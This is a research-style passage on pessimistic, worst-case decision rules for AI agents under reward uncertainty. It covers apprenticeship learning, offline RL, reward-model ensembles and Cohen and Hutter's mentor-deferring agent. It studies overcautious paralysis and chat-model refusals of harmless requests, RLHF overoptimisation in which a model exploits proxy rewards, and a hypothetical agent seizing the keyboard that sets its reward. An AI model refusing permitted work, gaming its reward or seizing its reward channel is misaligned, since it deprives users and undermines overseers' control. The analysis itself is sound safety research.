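Stephen Gardiner answers cases like Harsanyi's by restricting maximin to situations that meet the four conditions already applied to the shortcut. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the guaranteed minimum must itself be acceptable. A delivery robot that waits at its depot may meet this requirement, since a late parcel is tolerable. A car that stops in fast traffic doesn't, even if the strip ahead is a realistic and serious danger. Gardiner's condition that gains above the minimum matter little is also hard to satisfy for long, because someone who buys a robot presumably cares about what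 it achieves above zero.

The encyclopedia also describes an argument by the philosopher McKinnon, which is a better treatment of the fallback because it considers the worst case of both options. The worst case of taking precautions against catastrophic climate change is wasted money, while the worst case of not taking them is a planet on which survival is very difficult. Precaution here requires action, and it is the better choice because its worst case is bearable.

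Stephen Clarke, in a chapter of *Evaluating New Technologies*, objects that Gardiner's version covers a much narrower range of cases than advocates of strong precaution want. That may be a fair complaint from a campaigner, but the narrow range helps someone designing an agent see where maximin is appropriate. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that any single decision rule captures precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigational systems match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's conditions do. For a car, such practices might include slowing down, leaving more distance and pulling over, all of which differ from simply stopping dead.

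Martin Peterson argues that every serious version of the precautionary principle is inconsistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice. According to the encyclopedia, Randall replies that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes, a full ranking of them and at least relative probabilities, whereas the principle is meant for situations without these. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* responds by extending Peterson's results to cases where probabilities are missing or values can't be compared. Randall's reply wouldn't apply to an agent that uses inverse reward design, because the agent has a list of hypotheses, a numerical score for each plan and a posterior, even if that posterior is arbitrary about novel features.

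### A competent policy as the fallback

A designer can choose a fallback that people have already seen work, instead of hoping that inaction is harmless. For the car, the fallback might be to handle traffic the way a good driver does. The agent then departs from the fallback only when it expects to do better under every hypothesis.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, build a worst-case criterion on this idea. An apprentice watches an expert act in an environment where it knows the features but not their weights. Let $\mu(\psi)$ be the expected feature totals under a policy $\psi$, with later steps counting for less, and let $\mu_E$ be the expert's totals. The apprentice looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the expert:

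$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \left[w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E\right]$$

The weights in $w$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The expert's policy is now the reference point, because its advantage over itself is zero under every $w$.

If the apprentice can copy the expert, it can always get an advantage of zero, so the best worst-case advantage $v^*$ can't be negative. Syed and Schapire need one more step, because their apprentice chooses among mixtures of deterministic policies and the expert may not be deterministic. By the minimax theorem, $v^*$ is the same if the weights are chosen before the policy. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy is optimal and therefore at least as good as the expert. So $v^*$ is at least zero, and the apprentice's policy is worth at least as much as the expert's whatever the true weights are.

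A made-up example of a delivery robot shows the effect of changing the fallback. The robot's two features are parcels delivered and energy used, with energy counted as negative because less is better. The good expert uses 4 units of energy to deliver 6 parcels, while the poor expert uses 4 units and delivers none.

| Plan | Parcels | Energy | Lowest score, no expert | Lowest advantage over good expert | Lowest advantage over poor expert |
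|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the good expert | 6 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| New route | 7 | −3 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Slow route | 3 | −1 | −1 | −3 | +3 |
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

Without an expert, the robot stays idle, because all the weight might be on energy. Syed and Schapire also describe this version, in which the apprentice sets $\mu_E$ to zero. With the same hypotheses but the good expert as the reference point, staying idle is the worst plan in the table, because all the weight might be on parcels. The robot instead takes the new route, which beats the expert on both features.

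Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds such a policy over many rounds. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights, then moves weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. At the end, the apprentice picks one of the resulting policies at random and follows it throughout. The guarantee applies to the average over this random choice. At least one of the policies must meet the guarantee on its own, but which one depends on the true weights, which are unknown.

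In practice the guarantee also has an error term, $\epsilon$:

$$V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \epsilon$$

Here $V$ is a policy's true value and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The error comes from the limited number of demonstrations, approximations in planning and any part of the reward that the features can't represent. Suppose there are ten features with values between −1 and 1, and the other errors are negligible. By Syed and Schapire's formula, about 1,200 demonstrations are enough for 95% confidence that the average reward per step is within 0.3 of the guaranteed level, and about 120,000 are enough for 0.03. Fewer may be enough, but the guarantee of doing "no worse than the expert" can be loose when demonstrations are scarce.

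The guarantee is only as good as the expert, so it means little if the expert crashes often. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's earlier method matches the expert's feature totals, so its apprentice does almost as badly as a bad expert. Syed and Schapire's apprentice can do better, but a poor expert still influences its choices. With the poor expert in the table, the robot takes the slow route because the worst-case advantage is +3 instead of +1, which is the wrong choice if the owner mainly wants parcels delivered.

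The apprentice can beat the expert only because it knows which direction of each feature is good, and it doesn't know this for a novel feature. Syed and Schapire note that listing every feature twice, once with a minus sign, allows for rewards of either sign. But then every difference from the expert's totals loses reward under some weighting, so the largest worst-case advantage is zero, and the apprentice can achieve it only by matching those totals. It would refuse both to add gold and to save energy. This is paralysis again, but it differs from doing nothing, since an apprentice that copies a competent driver still keeps the car moving.

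The guarantee also requires the apprentice to act in the environment where it watched the expert. If the expert drove only on grass and dirt, the demonstrations don't show how the expert would handle lava. Copying the expert's usual route could take the robot through it, so the robot can no longer assume the fallback has a known value. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands control to a mentor, which has the advantage that the mentor could look at the lava and decide what to do.

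## What has worst-case caution cost in experiments?

The Lavaland experiment didn't measure how much true reward the robot lost by being cautious. Better measurements come from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets and from language models trained on learned rewards, where researchers can compare the true rewards of more and less pessimistic agents. Pessimism often raises the true reward in these experiments because it stops the agent from exploiting its own overestimates. It tends to lower the true reward most when the penalty is strong and the data contain few good actions.

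### Worst-case Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard method in which an agent estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The usual version assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Circumstances Beyond Its Control* (2003), Chris Gaskett proposed a version that also gives some weight to the worst action:

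$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\left[(1-\kappa)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \kappa \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor on later rewards, and $\kappa$ is the weight on the worst action. The uncertainty is about who will control the agent's next move, and does not cover the rewards or the effects of actions.

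In an invented example, a robot can walk along a ledge to a target worth 10 or take a safe detour worth 5. On the ledge it makes one more choice, in which stepping off gives a reward of −100. Ignoring the discount, the ledge is worth $10 - 110\kappa$, so the robot takes the detour once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.045.

At $\kappa = 1$, the robot plans as though all its later moves will be the worst available. If it can reach a drop from anywhere on the map, its best move is usually to get as far from the drop as possible, because discounting makes a later fall count for less. It would collect the target only from an adjacent square. This plan is overconservative because it guards against the robot's own later moves, and a competent robot would never step off the ledge.

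### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues study an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and looks for the sequence of actions with the highest worst-case return over all the dynamics and reward functions that fit the data and some prior knowledge. They study deterministic environments where similar states and actions have similar results. This similarity limits how bad an unseen action can be.

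Many practical methods use a simpler rule. When they estimate the value of the next state, they consider only actions that the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains for that state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')$$

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) shows that if this rule's estimates converge, they equal the values from a worst-case problem. In that problem, every unseen action leads to a dead end and earns the minimum reward, $-r_{\max}$, at every step from then on. An unseen action is therefore worth $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is −100, the lowest value any action could have, so an action missing from the data can never rank above one that is present, however good it really is.

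In this worst-case problem, the agent knows where unseen actions lead and is unsure only of their rewards. So the rule is equivalent to a worst-case reward criterion, although in practice the agent has to learn both rewards and dynamics from the data.

Ni and colleagues prefer a Bayesian alternative. Their agent keeps a posterior over models of the world, each with its own rewards and dynamics, and maximises the average return. It also keeps a history of what has happened since deployment, so it can identify which models are wrong and adapt.

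A choice between two arms, repeated for 100 rounds, illustrates the difference. Only the rewards are uncertain. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the dataset contains no pulls of arm 1. In an ensemble of reward models, several networks trained on the same data, predictions differed about ten times as much for arm 1 as for arm 0. With a large enough penalty for this disagreement, the agent always chose arm 0, regardless of arm 1's true reward. This is a very small example of paralysis, with arm 0 as the fallback. The Bayesian agent tried arm 1 and then settled on the better arm.

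If arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.9, never trying it reduces total reward over the 100 rounds by an average of 40. If the probability is 0.1, trying it ten times reduces total reward by an average of 4. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern. The Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the pessimistic one when arm 1 was the worse arm, and much better when arm 1 was the better arm.

This advantage depends on the agent surviving a bad pull and seeing its rewards after deployment, which an agent using inverse reward design can't do.

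### What a penalty costs simulated robots

Ni and colleagues also tested a full algorithm, NEUBAY, on 33 datasets of simulated robots that run, hop, manipulate objects and navigate mazes. NEUBAY trains 100 models to predict rewards and movements, then trains the agent on trajectories that these models generate. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

On average, leading pessimistic methods scored higher than NEUBAY on every group of tasks. The scores were 83.6 against 80.1 on the D4RL locomotion tasks and 73.3 against 64.7 on the NeoRL locomotion tasks. In the mazes, the best pessimistic method that also learned a model of the world scored 64.9, while NEUBAY scored 28.8. For object manipulation, the corresponding scores were 28.1 and 21.1. NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, with a statistically significant gain on 3 of them.

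NEUBAY's results depended heavily on the quality and coverage of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, and 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour that covered only a narrow range of situations. Averaging over models helps little when the data barely constrain what the models predict in unfamiliar situations.

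These comparisons can't isolate the effect of pessimism, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. Ni and colleagues therefore added a penalty to NEUBAY and kept its other settings unchanged. A penalty strength of 1 subtracts 1 from a predicted reward wherever the models' disagreement equals its average across the dataset.

| Penalty strength | D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | Object manipulation, 3 datasets | Mazes, 4 datasets |
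|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The strongest penalty lowered the score by more than 22 points on both sets of locomotion tasks. In the mazes, even the weakest penalty lowered it by 38 points. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets but had little effect on datasets that included expert behaviour, where the agent could do well by staying close to the data.

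A penalty greatly improved scores on some tasks, from 54.2 to 105.8 on one hopping dataset and from 24.5 to 48.2 on another. The best penalty strength differed between the two datasets, and the researchers found it by testing in the real environment. A designer with only a dataset couldn't run those tests and might easily choose a strength that does more harm than good.

The table probably overstates how much pessimism has to lower scores. Ni and colleagues had tuned NEUBAY's other settings without a penalty, and the averages for manipulation and mazes include only tasks with non-zero scores. The best pessimistic method also scored 64.9 across all six maze datasets, so the collapse seems to come from combining this particular penalty with NEUBAY.

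Removing pessimism also hurt performance unless something replaced it. NEUBAY normally stops a predicted trajectory when the models disagree more than they ever do on the dataset. When Ni and colleagues made it stop sooner, at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the dataset, the agent became far too optimistic and its average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

Every predicted trajectory ends with an estimate of all the reward still to come, and this estimate tends to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate keeps 90% of its weight after 10 predicted steps but only 8% after 256. Long trajectories can therefore control overestimation without a penalty. An agent that relies on short trajectories needs another correction, and pessimism provides it, as it did in An and colleagues' experiments with many value networks.

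All these scores are average returns, so they give little information about rare disasters. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

### Scoring text with several reward models

In the experiments on language models, only the reward is uncertain. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. Because the reward model is only a proxy, training may lead to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the true quality of the responses has begun to fall.

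Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ for a response:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{lowest}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_k)$$

Using the lowest score applies the worst-case criterion, with each reward model treated as a hypothesis. The penalised score subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance, which measures how much the models disagree. In the invented example below, three reward models score three responses, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

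| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashy | 11, 11, 2 | 8 | 2 | −1 |
| Plain | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unusual | 5, 5, 11 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Maximising the mean score selects the flashy response, even though one model detected a serious problem with it. Maximising the lowest score selects the unusual response. Maximising the penalised score selects the plain response, although all three models score the unusual one higher, because the variance penalty counts disagreement about how good a response is as heavily as disagreement about how bad it is.

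A variance penalty can nevertheless approximate a softened worst case. Suppose an adversary can shift weight towards the reward models that give a response low scores, but pays a price $\alpha$ for each unit of departure from equal weights, measured by a quantity called KL divergence. The response's score is then

$$-\alpha \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\alpha}\right) \approx R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\operatorname{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_k)$$

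Ni and colleagues use this approximation to relate penalties for uncertain dynamics to worst-case planning. A small $\alpha$ makes the exact score close to the lowest score, and a large one makes it close to the mean. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 1, for which the exact scores are 3.1 for the flashy response, 4.0 for the plain one and 5.4 for the unusual one. The exact rule therefore selects the unusual response, as the minimum does. The variance penalty rejects it because the approximation is poor when the models' scores differ this much.

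Coste and colleagues tested the three rules on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the people whose preferences the system was meant to learn. The researchers trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

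The first experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Scoring responses by the ensemble's lowest score or its penalised score produced no overoptimisation, even with 12,500 responses to choose from. Scoring them by the mean did produce overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

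Next they trained the language model itself with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Using the lowest or penalised score reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty on the KL divergence from the original model eliminated the rest without a noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality fell considerably.

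Disagreement among the reward models in each ensemble helps to explain these results. During training with noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the language model maximised the mean reward, but grew by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The language model that maximised the mean was apparently finding responses that some of the reward models overrated.

Coste and colleagues warn that using the lowest score can reduce performance because it is so conservative, but in their PPO experiments it matched or beat the average result from a single reward model at every KL penalty they tried. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the lowest and penalised scores for its own ensembles and leaves out the mean, which it describes as less effective.

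If all five reward models overrate long answers, the lowest of their scores for those answers will also be too high. Coste and colleagues didn't compare the ensembles with a perfectly informed system, so we can't tell from their results how many good but unusual responses using the lowest score ruled out.

### Pessimistic preference training

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into a single reward model. They first train it on human preferences in the usual way. They then fine-tune it to give lower scores to the responses it would itself select, while still predicting the preferences well:

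$$\min_r \max_{\pi}\ \left[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right] + c\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that reward model $r$ gives to the responses from policy $\pi$, $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the reward model's error on the preference data, and $c$ is the weight on that error. The policy $\pi$ selects the best of several responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ imitates the responses in the dataset and serves as the baseline, much as the expert did for Syed and Schapire's apprentice. A larger $c$ keeps the reward model closer to the data, which limits its pessimism.

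In the main test, a language model with 1 billion parameters summarised posts from the TL;DR dataset. A larger model compared each summary with one written by a person. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, with its KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
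| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, pessimism prevented a large amount of overoptimisation, raising the win rate from 7.2% to 40.8%. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model lowered the win rate by 4.8 points. Both protections address the same risk, and using them together made the language model too cautious.

The language model trained with the pessimistic reward model scored only 0.6 points higher than one trained with the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, which is too little to show that it writes better summaries. But it had moved much further from the reference policy. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that KL penalties exclude good policies along with bad ones. That is a reasonable interpretation for their pessimistic reward model, but removing the penalty when training with the ordinary one had disastrous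 results.

The advantage was clearer in a task where the language model continued film reviews in a positive tone. A single model supplied both the preference labels and the final evaluation, so the true reward was known. Pessimistic training scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for their idealised problem. If the true reward is among the reward models considered, then with high probability the selected policy is at most a calculable margin worse than any policy of the same type that the dataset covers. The guarantee doesn't extend to good policies that the dataset doesn't cover.

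### Choosing the best of many responses

A system can also apply pessimism after training, when it chooses between finished responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use one reward model and a second network that learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The second network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so Yu and colleagues treat the size of the error as a measure of uncertainty and subtract a multiple of it from the reward.

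They had a language model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 responses to each question, then checked whether the selected answer was correct. The second network learned only from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers more than maths. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of responses, followed by the accuracy with 512.

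| Test | Reward only | Reward and familiarity | Familiarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, adding familiarity to the reward improved final accuracy by 9.6 points. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and badly formatted. With the penalty for unfamiliarity, it dropped to 996th place.

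In a separate comparison on GSM8K, too much caution lowered accuracy slightly. With 512 responses, accuracy rose from 71.2% without the penalty to 81.0% at the best setting, then fell to 79.8% when the system ignored the reward model and simply chose the most familiar response. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked best. This is better evidence of how unreliable the reward model had become than of the value of familiarity.

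These tests also favor caution because an answer is either right or wrong, so an unusual response can't be much more valuable than a typical correct one. A system that rejected every unusual response would lose far more in a task where a few unusual ideas were worth a hundred ordinary ones.

A different approach, by Audrey Huang and others, keeps the distribution of selected responses close to the language model's usual output. Its accuracy doesn't fall as the number of responses grows, but according to Yu and colleagues, it usually struggles to beat ordinary best-of-$N$ selection with a well-chosen $N$. They say this is because it penalises all unusual responses equally, even those the reward model probably scores correctly.

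A system can also hedge without being pessimistic by choosing randomly among the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Weighting high scores too heavily favours actions whose scores are overestimated, while weighting them too lightly wastes useful information. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best on both performance measures for every type of scoring error.

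### Refusals by chat models

A chat model's refusals of harmless requests come from its training and its developer's policies, though they can resemble the behavior of an overconservative planner. The developer may train the model on examples of requests to decline, reward it for following written rules, or add a filter that blocks certain topics. None of these methods requires the model to consider several reward hypotheses or to compare responses by their lowest value under them. A model trained on a single reward function will learn to refuse whenever that function scores a refusal above an answer.

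Like other fallbacks, a refusal can do harm, for instance to someone who urgently needs to know whether two medicines are safe together. But a refusal isn't evidence of maximin planning, and a low refusal rate wouldn't show that maximin planning avoids paralysis.

Worst-case scoring could, in principle, make a chat model refuse more often. Suppose three reward models each score a polite refusal at 2, and score a helpful but unusual answer at 9, 8 and 1. The answer has the higher mean score (6 against 2), but the refusal has the higher worst-case score (2 against 1). Researchers could test for this by training two chat models that differ only in how their reward scores are combined, and counting how often each refuses harmless requests.

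Coste and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues did not report such a test. All three groups measured the quality or accuracy of responses, using language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier systems have. None of the studies in this section measures paralysis caused by explicit reward uncertainty in a frontier system.

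## Can pessimism be limited without losing its protection?

A single improbable hypothesis can block a plan under the worst-case criterion, so a natural remedy is to give such hypotheses less weight. A designer can leave out the least probable ones, average a plan's value over the worst part of the posterior, or average it over the worst few of many sampled rewards. In the shortcut example, the known route is worth 10, while the shortcut is worth 46 with probability 0.99 and −14 with probability 0.01. Any of these methods can get the agent to take the shortcut, but the agent will then also take it when its true value is −14.

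### Leaving out improbable models

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, limit pessimism with a credible set. Their agent has a countable collection of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after any history of actions. A world-model therefore includes a reward hypothesis. At each step, the agent takes the models in order of posterior probability until their total exceeds a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is the resulting set, the agent follows the policy

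$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history so far and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the discounted reward that model $\nu$ predicts for policy $\pi$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and Hutter call this agent $\beta$-pessimistic.

Suppose the two possible weights in the shortcut example are two world-models. If $\beta$ is below 0.99, the credible set contains only the +30 model, so the shortcut's worst case is 46 and the agent takes it. If $\beta$ is 0.99 or more, the set contains both models and the agent refuses. With the probabilities swapped, the −30 model enters the set first and the agent refuses at every $\beta$, whereas ordinary maximin makes the same choice whichever model is more probable.

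A credible set is sensitive to how finely the designer divides the possibilities. Suppose she replaces the +30 model with 990 nearly identical models, with weights between 29.5 and 30.5 and a probability of 0.1% each. The −30 model still has a probability of 1%, but it is now the most probable single model. It therefore enters the set first, and the agent refuses the shortcut at every $\beta$, although the agent's beliefs have hardly changed.

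### Why unprecedented events look worthless

Cohen and Hutter's safety guarantee relies on comparing two world-models. Let $\mu$ be the true world-model and $E$ an event that has never happened. Let $\mu_E$ be a model that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Because the two models make the same predictions until $E$ happens, no earlier evidence can favour one over the other. The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays at its prior value, $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$, where $w$ is a model's prior probability.

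While $\mu_E$ is in the credible set, any plan that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent instead chooses a plan with a positive worst-case value, or lets a trusted mentor choose if there is no such plan.

The protection can fail only if $\mu_E$ drops out of the set. Because its probability is always $c_E$ times that of $\mu$, this happens only if misleading evidence makes the truth look very improbable. A standard result, Doob's martingale inequality, limits how often that can occur: the chance that the truth's posterior probability ever falls to $1/c$ of its prior is at most $1/c$. Since $\mu_E$ is certain to be in the set while its probability exceeds $1-\beta$, the chance that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

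$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

The denominator is $w(\mu_E)$, the prior probability of the model in which $E$ is disastrous. If this probability is small compared with the share of the posterior the agent leaves out, the guarantee provides no protection.

For example, suppose $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.1. At $\beta = 0.95$ the bound is 50, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% requires $\beta = 0.99999$. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act first for a while, so that the agent begins with a much higher probability on the truth. If $w(\mu)$ rises to 0.5, $\beta = 0.9995$ is enough for the 1% bound.

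But this experience doesn't change $c_E$, which may be tiny. Suppose the prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, and describing $E$ takes 20 bits. Then $c_E$ is about one in a million, and a 1% bound requires a $\beta$ within about five billionths of 1. The method is appealing because designers don't have to describe the catastrophe they fear, but without a description they can't work out $c_E$ or know whether their $\beta$ is high enough.

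The same proof works when $E$ is good, such as the first time the robot picks up gold. Cohen and Hutter conclude, in a corollary titled "Change is useless", that with at least the probability the bound guarantees, no plan has a positive worst-case value at the moment it would first cause $E$. The corollary covers any event simple enough for the agent's world-models to detect.

As $\beta$ approaches 1, the set includes such models for more events. Almost anything is unprecedented under some description, including taking the known route for the 1,001st time. If $\beta$ were exactly 1, which Cohen and Hutter exclude, every action would have a worst-case value of zero, and the agent would leave every decision to its mentor. The agent can act only because $\beta$ is low enough to exclude most of these contrived models.

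With $\beta$ below 1, the agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2. For any $\beta$, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time.

A moderate $\beta$ may be enough when the hypothesis that protects people is fairly probable. Cohen and Hutter discuss an agent whose reward an operator types at a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever number someone enters, so the agent could gain by seizing the keyboard. In another, the reward is how satisfied the operators are, and seizing the keyboard would earn little. If both models are in the credible set, the worst-case value of seizing the keyboard is low. They offer this only as an informal argument and say such reassurances need more rigour.

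### Handing over to a mentor

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent needs some other way to learn about unfamiliar options. At each step, it draws one world-model from its posterior and one model of how the mentor behaves. It works out $X$, the value of following that mentor in that world, and compares it with $Y$, the best worst-case value it can get by itself. It also draws a random positive number $Z$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. The mentor chooses the action if

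$$X > Y + Z \quad \text{or} \quad Y = 0$$

For the shortcut, rescaling the values turns −14 into 0, 46 into 1 and the known route into 0.4. If $\beta$ is 0.995, the agent won't take the shortcut by itself, and $Y$ is 0.4. If it is sure that the mentor would take the shortcut, drawing the +30 model makes $X$ equal to 1. The agent draws that model with probability 0.99 and then defers if $Z$ is below 0.6, so it has about a 30% chance of deferring. If the mentor then takes the shortcut, the reward shows which model was right. But if the agent is sure that the mentor would keep to the known route, $X$ is also 0.4, so the agent never defers and never finds out what the shortcut is worth.

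The condition $Y = 0$ addresses one form of paralysis. When every action might be worthless, plain maximin ends in a tie, whereas this agent lets someone else decide. Cohen and Hutter assume the true rewards are always above some small positive number, which ensures that this case arises only finitely often.

Provably, the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. Each model either becomes accurate about the agent's future or loses its probability, so in the long run the worst model in the credible set is about as accurate as the best.

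These results don't give a time by which they will hold. In environments with traps that the agent can't escape, no general bound on its total losses is possible. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true world and the mentor's real policy are both among the agent's models, and they acknowledge that computing the posterior is intractable unless the collection of models is very simple. The mentor must be trustworthy too, because the guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's actions.

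The agent also sees its true reward at every step. An agent using inverse reward design doesn't, so it couldn't rule out that crossing the cell is terrible by watching the mentor cross it.

Raising $\beta$ strengthens the safety guarantee but weakens the case that the agent will be useful. Cohen and Hutter suggest judging a 99% pessimistic agent by how often people fail to exploit patterns that their evidence makes 99% likely to be real. They tentatively answer that this happens very often, so such an agent could outperform a human mentor. Yet at $\beta = 0.99$ the failure bound is above 1% for every event, and it is vacuous unless $w(\mu_E)$ exceeds 0.01. The true failure rate could be much lower than the bound, but nobody has shown that a single value of $\beta$ makes the agent both safe and useful.

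### Averaging over the worst part of the posterior

A credible set either includes a hypothesis or ignores it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is less abrupt, because it averages a plan's value over a chosen worst fraction of the posterior. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use it in a method they call BROIL. If $X$ is a plan's value and the fraction is $1-\alpha$, then

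$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma \left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \sigma - X)\big]\right)$$

The best $\sigma$ is roughly the threshold that separates the worst fraction of outcomes from the rest, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it. When $\alpha$ is 0.95, the average covers the worst 5% of outcomes. Value at risk is the threshold itself, so it ignores how bad outcomes get beyond it, and it is NP-hard to optimise.

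For the shortcut, let $q = 1-\alpha$ be the worst fraction. If $q$ is 1% or less, it contains only the −30 hypothesis and the CVaR is −14. For a larger $q$, the rest of the fraction contains outcomes worth 46:

$$\text{CVaR} = \frac{0.01 \times (-14) + (q - 0.01) \times 46}{q} = 46 - \frac{0.6}{q}$$

This exceeds 10 when $q$ is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. The agent therefore refuses the shortcut if it averages the worst 1% of outcomes and takes it if it averages the worst 5%, where the CVaR is 34.

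BROIL's full objective mixes the tail with the ordinary mean:

$$\max_\pi\ \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi, R)]$$

Here $R$ is the uncertain reward function and $\psi$ measures how well policy $\pi$ does under it. The agent maximises the mean at $\lambda = 1$ and considers only the tail at $\lambda = 0$. Even with the tail set at 1%, the agent takes the shortcut if $45.4\lambda - 14(1-\lambda)$ is above 10, which means $\lambda$ is above about 0.40. Brown and colleagues can solve the problem as a linear program when states and actions are finite and the agent knows the effects of its actions.

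They tested it on two small problems, with 2,000 sampled reward functions in each. In the first, a factory machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, and that chance grows as the machine ages. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, the agent that maximised the mean never replaced anything. The agent that considered only the tail acted more, because doing nothing was the risky choice. It sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Policies in between gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail.

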